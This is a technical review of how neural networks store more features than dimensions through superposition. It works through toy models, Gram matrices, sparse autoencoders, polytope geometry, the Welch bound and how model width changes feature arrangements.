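# How model width and scale change the geometry of superposed features

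## Features, overlapping directions and model width

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has such a list at every layer. The length of the list, which the designers fix before training, is the model width, m. Pythia-70M, a small open language model that appears in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), has a width of 512. Google's Gemma 2 2B, the test case in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), has a width of 2,304. A list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions, the activation space, so researchers can describe what a network represents in terms of directions and angles.

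A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Under the linear representation hypothesis, the network represents each feature along a vector called its feature direction. The activation is then roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

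The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition already depends on width, and it assumes that a property that shares neurons with others in a narrow network is the same property that has its own neuron in a wide one.

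### Why directions overlap

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer but seem to represent millions of concepts, a mismatch that *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses to introduce the subject to mathematicians. If a model stores all those concepts as directions, many of the directions must overlap. The overlap between two feature directions is their inner product, which for vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. It causes interference, the false signal that one active feature produces in the readout of another.

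A worked example in *Math for AI safety* has five features in a plane, with directions that form a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are active, each with strength 1, the activation measured along the first feature's direction is 1.31 instead of 1, because the second feature's direction has a component of 0.31 along the first.

Many directions can fit into a high-dimensional space with much less overlap than in the plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reviews a classical lower bound on this overlap. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least (n − m) / (m(n − 1)), which is close to 1/m when n far exceeds m. A million directions therefore need a typical overlap of only about 0.02 at the width of Gemma 2 2B and about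 0.04 at the width of Pythia-70M. But a readout picks up a little from every active feature, and these amounts add up. Interference stays low only if few features are active at the same time, so the theory depends heavily on sparsity, meaning how rarely a feature is active.

### The toy model

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so most of the theory rests on a very small network that Elhage and colleagues defined, in which the experimenter makes up the features.

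The input x has n entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero most of the time. With probability p it is active, and then its value is a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses the input to a hidden vector h = Wx of width m. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h:

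x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is the same matrix transposed, so the network reads each feature along the direction on which it wrote it. The bias b is a list of n adjustable constants, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error small, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

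The input represents the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, so the toy model is in effect a narrower version of that network.

Substituting h = Wx gives the output for a single feature, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split into signal and interference:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

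The first term is the feature's value multiplied by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference from all the other features. The network passes a feature through at full strength if its direction has length one, and has dropped the feature if the length is zero.

Without the ReLU the model is linear, and its loss takes a simple form, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

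L ∼ Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as features get directions of full length, which is the benefit of representing them. The second sum is the penalty for interference, and it grows with every overlap between directions, whether positive or negative.

When features are independent, a linear model gains nothing by making them share dimensions. Suppose it has two features and one dimension. The feature directions are then two numbers, w₁ and w₂, which at the best overall scale are the cosine and sine of some angle θ. The loss is I₁ sin²θ + I₂ cos²θ, a weighted average of the loss from dropping feature 1 and the loss from dropping feature 2, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. The model therefore does best by keeping the more important feature whole and dropping the other, though sharing does equally well if both are equally important. In a run with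 20 features of declining importance and a width of 5, the linear model of Elhage and colleagues kept the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and discarded the rest. Prieto and colleagues point out that a linear model trained on correlated features can overlap their directions usefully, since each feature then helps to reconstruct the others.

Shi and colleagues work through how a ReLU changes the result for the same two features in one dimension, with each feature either on or off. The network encodes the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so h = x₁ − x₂, and decodes them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is on, both outputs are exactly right, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The scheme fails only when both are on, since h is then zero and both features are decoded as off. This happens with probability p², for a total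 expected error of 2p². Keeping one feature and always decoding the other as zero gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 for encoding both and 0.01 for keeping one. Encoding both has the lower error when p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the network guesses the dropped feature's average instead of zero. A linear readout of the same h recovers only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are.

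The general case follows the same pattern. When features are rare, almost every input that is not empty has exactly one active feature. For such inputs, with the active value set to 1, the loss of the ReLU model is

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

With a ReLU, benefit and interference both remain, but negative overlaps no longer add to the loss. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps. This weakens the true signal, but the network can compensate with longer vectors. The remaining interference comes from two or more features firing together. As p, the probability that a feature is active, falls, this interference shrinks faster than the loss from leaving a feature out. In the 20-feature experiment, the ReLU model behaved like the linear one on dense inputs. As the inputs grew sparser, it represented more and more features beyond the fifth, and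 the less important ones were the first to share dimensions.

Superposition loses some information. For example, three features can be represented by directions in a plane at 120° to each other. The ReLU readout recovers any one active feature exactly, but when all three are active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so no readout can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

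Elhage and colleagues were doubtful about how much of this carries over to real networks. But their model is still used, and it suits questions about width because the experimenter sets m. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) call m the model width and vary it with all features equally important. They studied this because it was still unclear how width and data statistics together determine the arrangement of features when n and m are both large.

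### The Gram matrix

If two toy models of different widths are trained on the same n features, their matrices W can't be subtracted or compared entry by entry, because one has more rows than the other. Even at equal width, the individual entries would mean little. The network's output depends on W only through the product WᵀW, which stays the same when all the model's directions are rotated together. Two training runs can therefore end with different numbers in every entry of W and still compute the same function.

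Rotating a language model's hidden coordinates and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match also leaves its input-output behaviour unchanged. Any rotation works if the model uses RMSNorm, but with LayerNorm the rotation must keep one particular direction fixed. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated five language models this way and found that some published measurements gave different results after the rotation.

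The Gram matrix WᵀW has n rows and n columns, whatever the width of the model. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, which show which features the model represents. Every other entry is the overlap between two features. For the three directions at 120°, the Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. A model of width 3 could give the same three features perpendicular directions, which would change the off-diagonal entries to 0. The two models' W matrices have different shapes, but their Gram matrices can be compared entry by entry. If two models of equal width have the same Gram matrix, their feature directions differ by at most a rotation or a reflection.

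The Gram matrix, which records the lengths and overlaps of a model's feature vectors, has rank at most m in a model of width m. A model with more features than dimensions therefore cannot represent every feature fully while keeping them all from overlapping. Widening the model relaxes this limit, but a wider model could still have exactly the same Gram matrix as a narrower one and leave its extra dimensions empty. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces this result.

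A low similarity score between two networks does not prove that they have different features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied two systems, possibly of different widths, that encode identical features along different directions. They proved that two standard similarity scores, applied to the raw activations, approach a value that depends only on the two Gram matrices. If both systems have width m and choose directions for their n features independently at random, the score is about m/n, or roughly a tenth for 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features. The proof assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance, and trained networks are unlikely to choose their directions independently, so real scores may well be higher.

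The Gram matrix is harder to obtain for a language model because its rows and columns correspond to features, and nobody has a list of the model's features. Its entries also depend partly on convention. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that stretching the space of token vectors at the model's output, and applying the compensating change to the vectors they multiply, changes the angles between tokens but leaves every predicted probability the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

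### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary size

Researchers mostly estimate feature directions in a real model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained on the model's activations. The SAE turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes or caps the count of nonzero numbers. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. A latent is a candidate feature, but it may be only a fragment of a feature or a blend of several.

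Researchers choose the dictionary size, which is the number of latents, and it has no fixed relation to the model width. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, which is 2,304 dimensions wide. Of the two language models in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, the wider one has the smaller dictionary. Mamba-130M, with width 768, has 12,288 latents, while Pythia-70M, with width 512, has 32,768.

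Dictionary size does not measure how many features a model has either. In the largest of the three Gemma dictionaries, with an average of about 20 active latents per token, 22% of the latents (about 14,000) fired at least once on the test data under one standard training recipe, and 90% (about 59,000) did under another. Both recipes were used on the same layer of the same model.

Much of the SAE literature uses "width" for the size of the dictionary, which can be confused with the width of the model. For instance, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes an SAE "with width 16k" for Gemma 3 270M, a model whose width is 640. That SAE comes from Google's Gemma Scope line. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can use these SAEs to try to pair the latents of a small model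 with those of a larger one in the same family.

Latents in models of different widths might be matched by when they fire or by how their directions sit relative to all the others. Only the second method directly uses the Gram matrix. A wider model can represent features that the narrower one dropped, and it can shrink or rearrange the overlaps among the features the narrower one already had. Which parts of the arrangement stay the same as a model widens, and does feature matching depend on the parts that change?

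## Small toy models: phase changes and polytopes

A toy model with two features and one dimension has to either drop a feature or represent both in the same dimension. Elhage and colleagues used this case to map when each happens. They fixed the importance of one feature, the main feature, at 1 and varied the importance I of the other, which they call the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the activation probability p from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others.

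### Two features in one dimension

On dense inputs, the model represents only the more important feature in the dimension. The weights are W = [1, 0] if that is the main feature and W = [0, 1] if it is the extra feature. On sparse inputs, the model represents both features in opposite directions along the same dimension, as an antipodal pair with W = [1, −1].

A short calculation shows roughly where the boundaries lie. As with on-or-off features, an antipodal pair with zero bias goes wrong only when both features are active. The larger value then comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Each output is therefore wrong by the smaller of the two values. For two independent values uniform on [0, 1], the square of the smaller averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p². Sharing therefore costs

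p²(1 + I)/6

If the model drops the extra feature, it can still use the bias to output the feature's average, p/2. The remaining error is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4, so dropping costs

I(p/3 − p²/4)

For I up to 1, sharing has the lower loss when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

The boundary is at p = 4/7 (about 0.57) when the features are equally important, and at 0.16 when I is 0.1. When I is above 1, dropping the main feature adds less loss than dropping the other, and the same steps give a boundary of 4/(5 + 2I), which is again 0.16 when I is 10. Features of similar importance therefore share a dimension over the widest range of sparsity.

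The lowest possible loss is the lower of the two curves, which have different slopes where they cross. At equal importance, they cross at p = 4/7, where the loss from sharing rises with a slope of 0.38 and the loss from dropping rises with a slope of 0.05. As p increases past 4/7, the slope of the lowest loss jumps from 0.38 to 0.05, and the best weight for the extra feature jumps from −1 to 0. In physics, a jump in slope like this marks a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely, for any discontinuous change, but the strict term applies to the limit of an infinitely large system.

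The calculation compares only three hand-picked sets of weights. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for all weights, leaving out the biases. He found another solution for dense inputs when both features are important, in which both weights are near 1/√2 and the model outputs the average of the two features in place of each. At equal importance, this gives the same loss as dropping one feature and outputting its mean, so it isn't an improvement in a model with biases. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity, which explains why the measured diagram is blurry where the three regions meet. Some settings have two minima, so a training run can settle in the worse one.

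With three features in two dimensions, there are more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues gave two features importance 1 and again varied an extra one. They compared four solutions:

- drop the extra feature
- drop one of the main features
- pair the extra feature with a main feature
- pair the two main features and give the extra feature a dedicated dimension

The formulas above also apply here. When I is below 1, the model either pairs the extra feature with a main one or drops it, with the same boundary as before. When I is above 1, the extra feature gets a dedicated dimension at any sparsity. The two main features then share the other dimension when p is below 4/7, with a loss of p²/3, and the model drops one of them when p is above 4/7.

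The comparison leaves out the triangle, in which all three features share the plane at 120° to each other. The omission probably does little harm. For sparse features of equal importance, with unit lengths and no bias, the triangle has a loss of about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for a pair plus a dedicated dimension.

### Feature dimensionality

Larger models need a measure of how much room each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues define the feature dimensionality of feature i as

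Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the feature vectors together lie along its direction. A feature with a dedicated dimension has D = 1, and a dropped feature has D = 0.

In an antipodal pair, the feature and its opposite each contribute 1 to the denominator, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each feature has two others at 72°, with squared overlaps of 0.095, and two at 144°, with squared overlaps of 0.655. The denominator is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, and D = 2/5. Lengthening all five vectors by the same factor doesn't change D. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by ‖wᵢ‖² leaves only entries of the Gram matrix, so D has the same meaning in models of any width.

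*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies the same quantity under the name capacity. It proves that the feature dimensionalities of a model of width m add up to at most m. The pentagon reaches this limit in its plane, since its five features have dimensionality 2/5 each and 5 × 2/5 = 2.

### 400 features in 30 dimensions

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 equally important features and a width of 30, varying only the sparsity. To count the features a model had learned, they added up the squared lengths of all the feature vectors, since a represented feature contributes about 1 and a dropped one about 0. Dividing the width by this count gives the average number of dimensions per feature.

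As the inputs became sparser, this average fell unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. The plateau at 1/2 comes from antipodal pairs, which the models used over a wide range of sparsity. The plateau at 1 occurs with dense inputs, where the model stores 30 directions of the input space without favouring individual features. The average is then 1 even though no feature need have its own dimension.

The values of D for individual features clustered at a few fractions. Each fraction corresponds to a particular shape whose corners are the tips of the feature vectors.

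| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face turned by 45°. Such shapes, in any number of dimensions, are called polytopes. Features that the model had not learned formed another cluster at 0.

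Several other groups have reproduced these results. In comments published with the paper, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI report similar plots of feature dimensionality, and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reports reproducing the plot of dimensions per feature. The clusters are sharper in some runs than in others. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later found that the shapes were often cleaner when there were more features for the same number of dimensions, and that longer training also seemed to help.

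### Why these shapes appear

Many of the shapes are familiar from the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. The connection comes from the loss for inputs with one active feature. Suppose that all represented features are equally important, that their vectors have length one, and that the biases are zero. The benefit of representing them is then fixed, and the only part of the loss that depends on the arrangement is

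Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

This works like a repulsion between directions, except that it stops once two directions are at least 90° apart.

An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions that are all at least 90° apart, and m antipodal pairs reach this limit. A model can therefore represent up to two features per dimension without any interference on inputs with one active feature. With more features than that, some overlaps must be positive. This probably explains why the models keep using antipodal pairs for so long as sparsity increases.

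The triangle and the tetrahedron also have only negative overlaps. They belong to a family called simplexes, in which k + 1 features share k dimensions. A simplex loses only one direction of the input space, the one along which all its features are equally active. Sparse inputs rarely have a large component in that direction, so the loss is small.

The match with the Thomson problem is less obvious for larger numbers of electrons. Five electrons form a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. If five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have D = 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues found features at 2/3 and 1/2 and no cluster at 3/5. The poles are perpendicular to the equator, so the bipyramid splits into a triangle and an antipodal pair. Each feature in the triangle has D = 2/3 and each in the pair has D = 1/2, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 =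 3 dimensions. In the same way, the seven-cornered pentagonal bipyramid splits into a pentagon and a pair, and the octahedron splits into three pairs.

Combining shapes in perpendicular subspaces like this is called a tegum product. Features in different subspaces have zero overlap, so they don't interfere with each other, and a feature in a pair gets interference from only one other feature. This makes it less likely that several sources of interference add up. Elhage and colleagues suggest that tegum products may also explain why shapes from ordinary three-dimensional geometry appear in a 30-dimensional space, since the best arrangements in many dimensions may often be products of shapes in one, two or three dimensions.

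Scherlis and colleagues proved a more general version. The feature dimensionalities add up to the full width m if and only if the feature vectors fall into mutually perpendicular blocks and the vectors in each block are spread evenly over the directions it covers. The blocks can be any size, up to a single block that fills the whole space, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain why Elhage and colleagues found small ones.

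Scherlis and colleagues attribute the small blocks to a trade-off. In a large block, the model can divide the dimensions among the features in any proportion, but each feature vector's squared length must be proportional to the feature's D. Small blocks allow less choice of D, because the values in each block must add up to a whole number. But the model can scale each block independently, which gives it more control over the lengths. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues seems to benefit from this control.

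Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, derive the same structure from the m × m matrix WWᵀ, which stays the same if the features are listed in a different order. In their example, a triangle of unit vectors fills a plane and an antipodal pair fills the line perpendicular to it. WWᵀ stretches vectors in the plane by 3/2 and vectors on the line by 2, and the reciprocals of these numbers, 2/3 and 1/2, are the feature dimensionalities. When the feature dimensionalities add up to the full width, one can therefore find the blocks and the value of D in each without knowing which features belong together.

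### Which features get room

Scherlis and colleagues also asked why so many features end up at exactly 0 or exactly 1. They treat the width as a limited amount of room that training divides among the features. If the division is optimal, moving a little room from one shared feature to another can't reduce the loss, so a little extra room must reduce the loss by the same amount for every shared feature. A feature stays at 0 if its first bit of room would reduce the loss by less than this amount, and at 1 if its last bit reduces the loss by more.

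Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in a feature's room is worth more than the one before, the best division gives each feature either all the room it can use or none. In the models that Scherlis and colleagues studied, returns increase on dense inputs and diminish on sparse ones.

To calculate the division exactly, they used a different toy model, which has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, its loss is

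(k − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The two sums again represent benefit and interference. The number k is the average fourth power of a feature's value. It is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large, so sparsity gives the benefit more weight relative to the interference. Features share dimensions only if k is above 3. If the nonzero values are uniform on an interval around zero, k is 9/(5p), so sharing starts when p falls below 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 of the two-feature case, although the two models have different tasks.

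The solution has a threshold λ, which depends on the width. A feature with vᵢ above λ gets a dedicated dimension, and the model drops a feature with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1). Features between these limits share dimensions. At p = 0.05, k is 36, so the lower limit is about 6% of the importance a feature needs for a dedicated dimension.

All of this model's features share one large block rather than forming small polytopes, except those that are dropped or have a dedicated dimension. Scherlis and colleagues varied one feature's importance and the sparsity in both models. In their model, that feature's D changed fairly steadily once inputs were sparse. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, it stayed near 1/2 over a large region, which fits antipodal pairs. So the shapes depend on what the network has to compute as well as on the data.

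### From a pentagon to two pairs

Features in a language model are unlikely to be equally rare, so Elhage and colleagues tested how a polytope changes when one feature is rarer or more common than the rest. They trained models with five features and a width of 2. When every feature was active 5% of the time, the feature vectors formed a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed how often one feature was active.

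When that feature was active more often, the other four moved away from it. When it was active less often, they moved closer. At first the pentagon only stretched, but once the feature was about 2.5 times sparser than the others, the best solution changed abruptly. The model dropped that feature, and the other four formed two antipodal pairs at right angles to each other.

This is another case of crossing loss curves. Dropping a feature that is active 5% of the time adds about 0.05/3, or 0.017, to the loss. At 2% it adds only 0.007. The pentagon still adds loss for the other four features because neighbours overlap positively, so once the fifth feature is rare enough, dropping it gives a lower total loss. The paper traces both curves and confirms that they cross. Many of the angles between the other four features changed, even though those features were just as common and as important as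 before.

They traced the curves by using the fact that gradient descent has trouble moving from one shape to another, so many runs end in a suboptimal shape. For clean results, they had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied this problem for models of width 2, in the limit where every input has exactly one active feature. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. For six features, the main candidates compare as follows:

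| Shape | Dropped features | Length of vectors | Bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 1 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 0 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.048 |

The square, made of two antipodal pairs, has no interference on such inputs, so all of its loss comes from the two features it drops. The pentagon, with its negative bias and longer vectors, reconstructs an active feature of value 1 as 1.09 and that feature's two neighbours as 0.14 instead of 0. The hexagon has more interference, but it drops no features and has the lowest loss of the three.

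Chen and colleagues followed 400 training runs and saw the loss plateau at values corresponding to polygons they had classified. Runs moved from squares to pentagons, but they never saw one move from a pentagon to a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues also note that their models don't arrange six independent features in a hexagon. This may be because several features are sometimes active at once in their data, or because gradient descent gets stuck.

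The amount of training data also affects the shape. Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. With few training examples, the posterior favours simple solutions, even if their loss is higher. For six features, most of the probability moved from pentagons to hexagons at around 600 to 700 examples, close to the 600 that their theory predicted. Two models with the same features and width can therefore differ in shape because of where training got stuck or how much data they had, so a difference between two models of unequal width isn't necessarily due to width.

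### What doubling the width does

Elhage and colleagues conclude from the run with 400 features that the width itself matters little to the geometry. As long as there are many more features than dimensions, doubling the width just doubles the number of features the model learns. Similarly, when the features had unequal importance, a model with 80 features and a width of 20 looked like an enlarged version of one with 20 features and a width of 5.

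This is plausible because the blocks are perpendicular and so don't interfere with each other. An antipodal pair takes up one dimension and a pentagon takes up two, whatever the model's width. A model of width 60 can therefore fill its first 30 dimensions as a model of width 30 would, then do the same with the other 30.

Even if this is right, the two models' Gram matrices can differ. When the features are independent and identical, nothing in the data determines which of them form a pair. Feature 7 might be opposite feature 112 in the narrow model and opposite feature 305 in the wide one. The same angles would occur in the same proportions, but between different features, so a method that matches features by their overlaps with particular other features would fail.

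The rule also has to fail once the model represents every feature. Antipodal pairs can hold all 400 features in 200 dimensions, and any further width can only give features more room. In the sum-of-squares model of Scherlis and colleagues, n equally important sparse features each get m/n of a dimension at any width m below n. Doubling the width therefore adds no new features and doubles each feature's share, up to a full dimension. If importance varies, a greater width lowers the threshold λ, so some dropped features start to share dimensions and some shared features get a dedicated one.

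Guo and colleagues studied much larger versions of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They found that the number of features per dimension varies and peaks near the width at which the model first represents every feature. They associate polytopes with models that have few dimensions and few active features.

Elhage and colleagues write that the polytope structure seems "too elegant to be true" and that there is a good chance it is at least partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues point out that the arrangements change with the training objective and with correlations between features. The features in the 400-feature run were independent, equally important and equally rare, but the features of a language model are almost certainly none of these.

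## Large toy models: what added width changes

Researchers can describe a polytope with five or eight corners angle by angle, but with thousands of features, the Gram matrix has millions of entries. Theories of large models therefore mostly use summary quantities, such as the typical overlap, the total interference on a feature and the number of features a model represents.

### The Welch bound

The lower bound on the average squared overlap has a short proof, which Shi and colleagues outline. The Gram matrix of n unit-length feature vectors in m dimensions has 1s on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the matrix has rank at most m. When m numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. This is also the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix. The diagonal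 entries contribute n, leaving at least n(n − m)/m for the n(n − 1) other entries, or an average of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) each.

The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of this average:

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of n feature directions in a model of width m. It is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m. For 50,000 features, it is about 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.015 at a width of 4,096, which correspond to angles of about 88° and 89°. Adding more features has little effect on the bound at these sizes, and doubling the number to 100,000 at a width of 768 raises it by less than 1%.

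The vectors have the lowest average squared overlap when they spread evenly over all directions of the space, an arrangement called a tight frame. The largest overlap reaches the Welch bound only if every pair also has the same overlap, apart from its sign. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the vectors in these equiangular tight frames as being as close to perpendicular as that many vectors can be. Such a frame of n vectors in m dimensions can exist only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2, so 50,000 features require a width of at least 316.

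The average squared overlap between features reveals little about how they are arranged. If n features are unit vectors that form a tight frame in m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to n/m − 1. With twice as many features as dimensions, this sum is 1. A feature in an antipodal pair has one overlap of −1 and no others, while a feature in a spread-out arrangement has thousands of tiny overlaps. Both arrangements have the same average squared overlap and the same feature dimensionality of 1/2. They can be distinguished by how the sum is divided among the other features.

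### Interference as noise

*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) studied this division in models with up to 8,192 equally rare and equally important features. Its toy model uses one matrix to compress the input and a separate one to read it out. The product of the two matrices acts as the Gram matrix, with signal strengths on the diagonal and interference elsewhere. In a model with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and the biases all close to −0.18, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero.

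To check whether a few large entries dominate, they computed for each feature i

Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|³ / ( Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ² )^(3/2)

where W is the product matrix. This number is 1 if the feature overlaps with only one other, as in an antipodal pair, and about 0.61 in a regular pentagon. If a feature overlaps equally with k others, it is 1/√k, or about 0.011 for 8,191 others. Cowsik and colleagues took the highest value in each model and found that it moved towards zero as the number of features grew, over the whole range of sparsity and width they tested.

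When no small set of overlaps dominates, the interference on a feature is a sum of many small contributions and approximately follows a Gaussian distribution. Only its mean and variance then affect the loss, and the bias can cancel the mean. The loss therefore depends only on the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the spread of the interference, not on which features overlap with which.

Cowsik and colleagues tested this by constructing weights by hand. They chose a highly regular matrix that looks like a Persian rug and has the smallest possible spread of interference, then tuned the diagonal entry and the bias. The resulting model had essentially the same loss as trained models, although its individual overlaps were quite different. So in large models too, two training runs can produce different overlaps between the same pair of features.

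The diagonal entries were less uniform in smaller models. With 128 features, they varied noticeably, especially when features were rare and the model was narrow. The comparison across sizes kept p fixed, so the larger models also had more features active at once. The runs therefore don't separate the effect of size from that of having many active features.

### Partial and full representation

Cowsik and colleagues assume that a model represents every feature equally well. Guo and colleagues tested whether this holds at every width, using the toy model that has the same matrix for compression and readout. Their main runs had 10,000 equally important features. On average, 50 were active, with values uniform between 0 and 2. Every feature vector started with length one in a random direction.

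At small widths, training split the features into two groups, even though they all had the same statistics in the data. The vectors in one group had lengths of order 1, and those in the other shrank almost to zero. Lengths and biases were nearly equal within each group. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the width grew, the model represented more features, until the group with near-zero vectors disappeared at a critical width. Above that width, in full representation, all 10,000 features had vectors of nearly equal length. With 50 active features, full representation began at a width of about 350, or almost 29 features per dimension.

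To count the represented features, they used

r = ( Σ ‖wᵢ‖² )² / Σ ‖wᵢ‖⁴

which equals k if k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. The fraction r/n rose to 1 without a jump, so they describe the change as a continuous phase transition, unlike the abrupt switches in the two-feature model. In their runs r was always greater than m, so even the partial representations used superposition. Ten random seeds gave almost the same loss and the same fraction of represented features.

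Cowsik and colleagues report that the diagonal entries became equal across their whole range of settings, which does not obviously fit with a split into two groups. Their separate readout matrix may explain some of the difference, but neither paper tests this.

### The random-projection approximation

Guo and colleagues explain the transition with an approximation that treats interference as noise, in five steps:

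1. Assume that r features have vectors of the same length s and the same bias b, and that the other n − r vectors are zero.
2. Take the variance of a dropped feature as its error, as in the two-feature model. For rare features with values between 0 and 2, this is about 4p/3, whatever the width.
3. Treat the interference on a represented feature as Gaussian noise with mean zero. For s = 1, its variance is the number of active represented features, times the average squared activation of 4/3, times the lowest possible average squared overlap, (r − m)/(m(r − 1)).
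4. Find the s and b that give represented features the smallest error under this noise.
5. Add up the errors of both groups and choose the r between m and n that gives the lowest total.

When r is much larger than m, the average squared overlap in step 3 is close to 1/m, which is also the average for independent random directions, hence the name. With all 10,000 features represented and 50 of them active, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.43 at width 350 and 0.20 at width 1,400, compared with an average active value of 1.

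If many features are active but they are still a small fraction of the total, the steps lead to simple formulas. Write E for the average number of active features, so that p = E/n. The loss per feature is then about

(2/3) p² r² ln(n/E) / (mn) + (1 − r/n) · 4p/3

The first term is the error from interference, which grows with the square of r because each added feature receives interference and also causes it for all the others. The second term is the error from dropped features. The total is lowest at

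r = nm / (E ln(n/E))

or at r = n if this expression exceeds n. The critical width is therefore E ln(n/E), or about 265 for the main runs. This is somewhat below the observed 350, but the formula describes how the critical width scales and is less accurate about its exact value. Carrying out the five steps numerically gives a better match.

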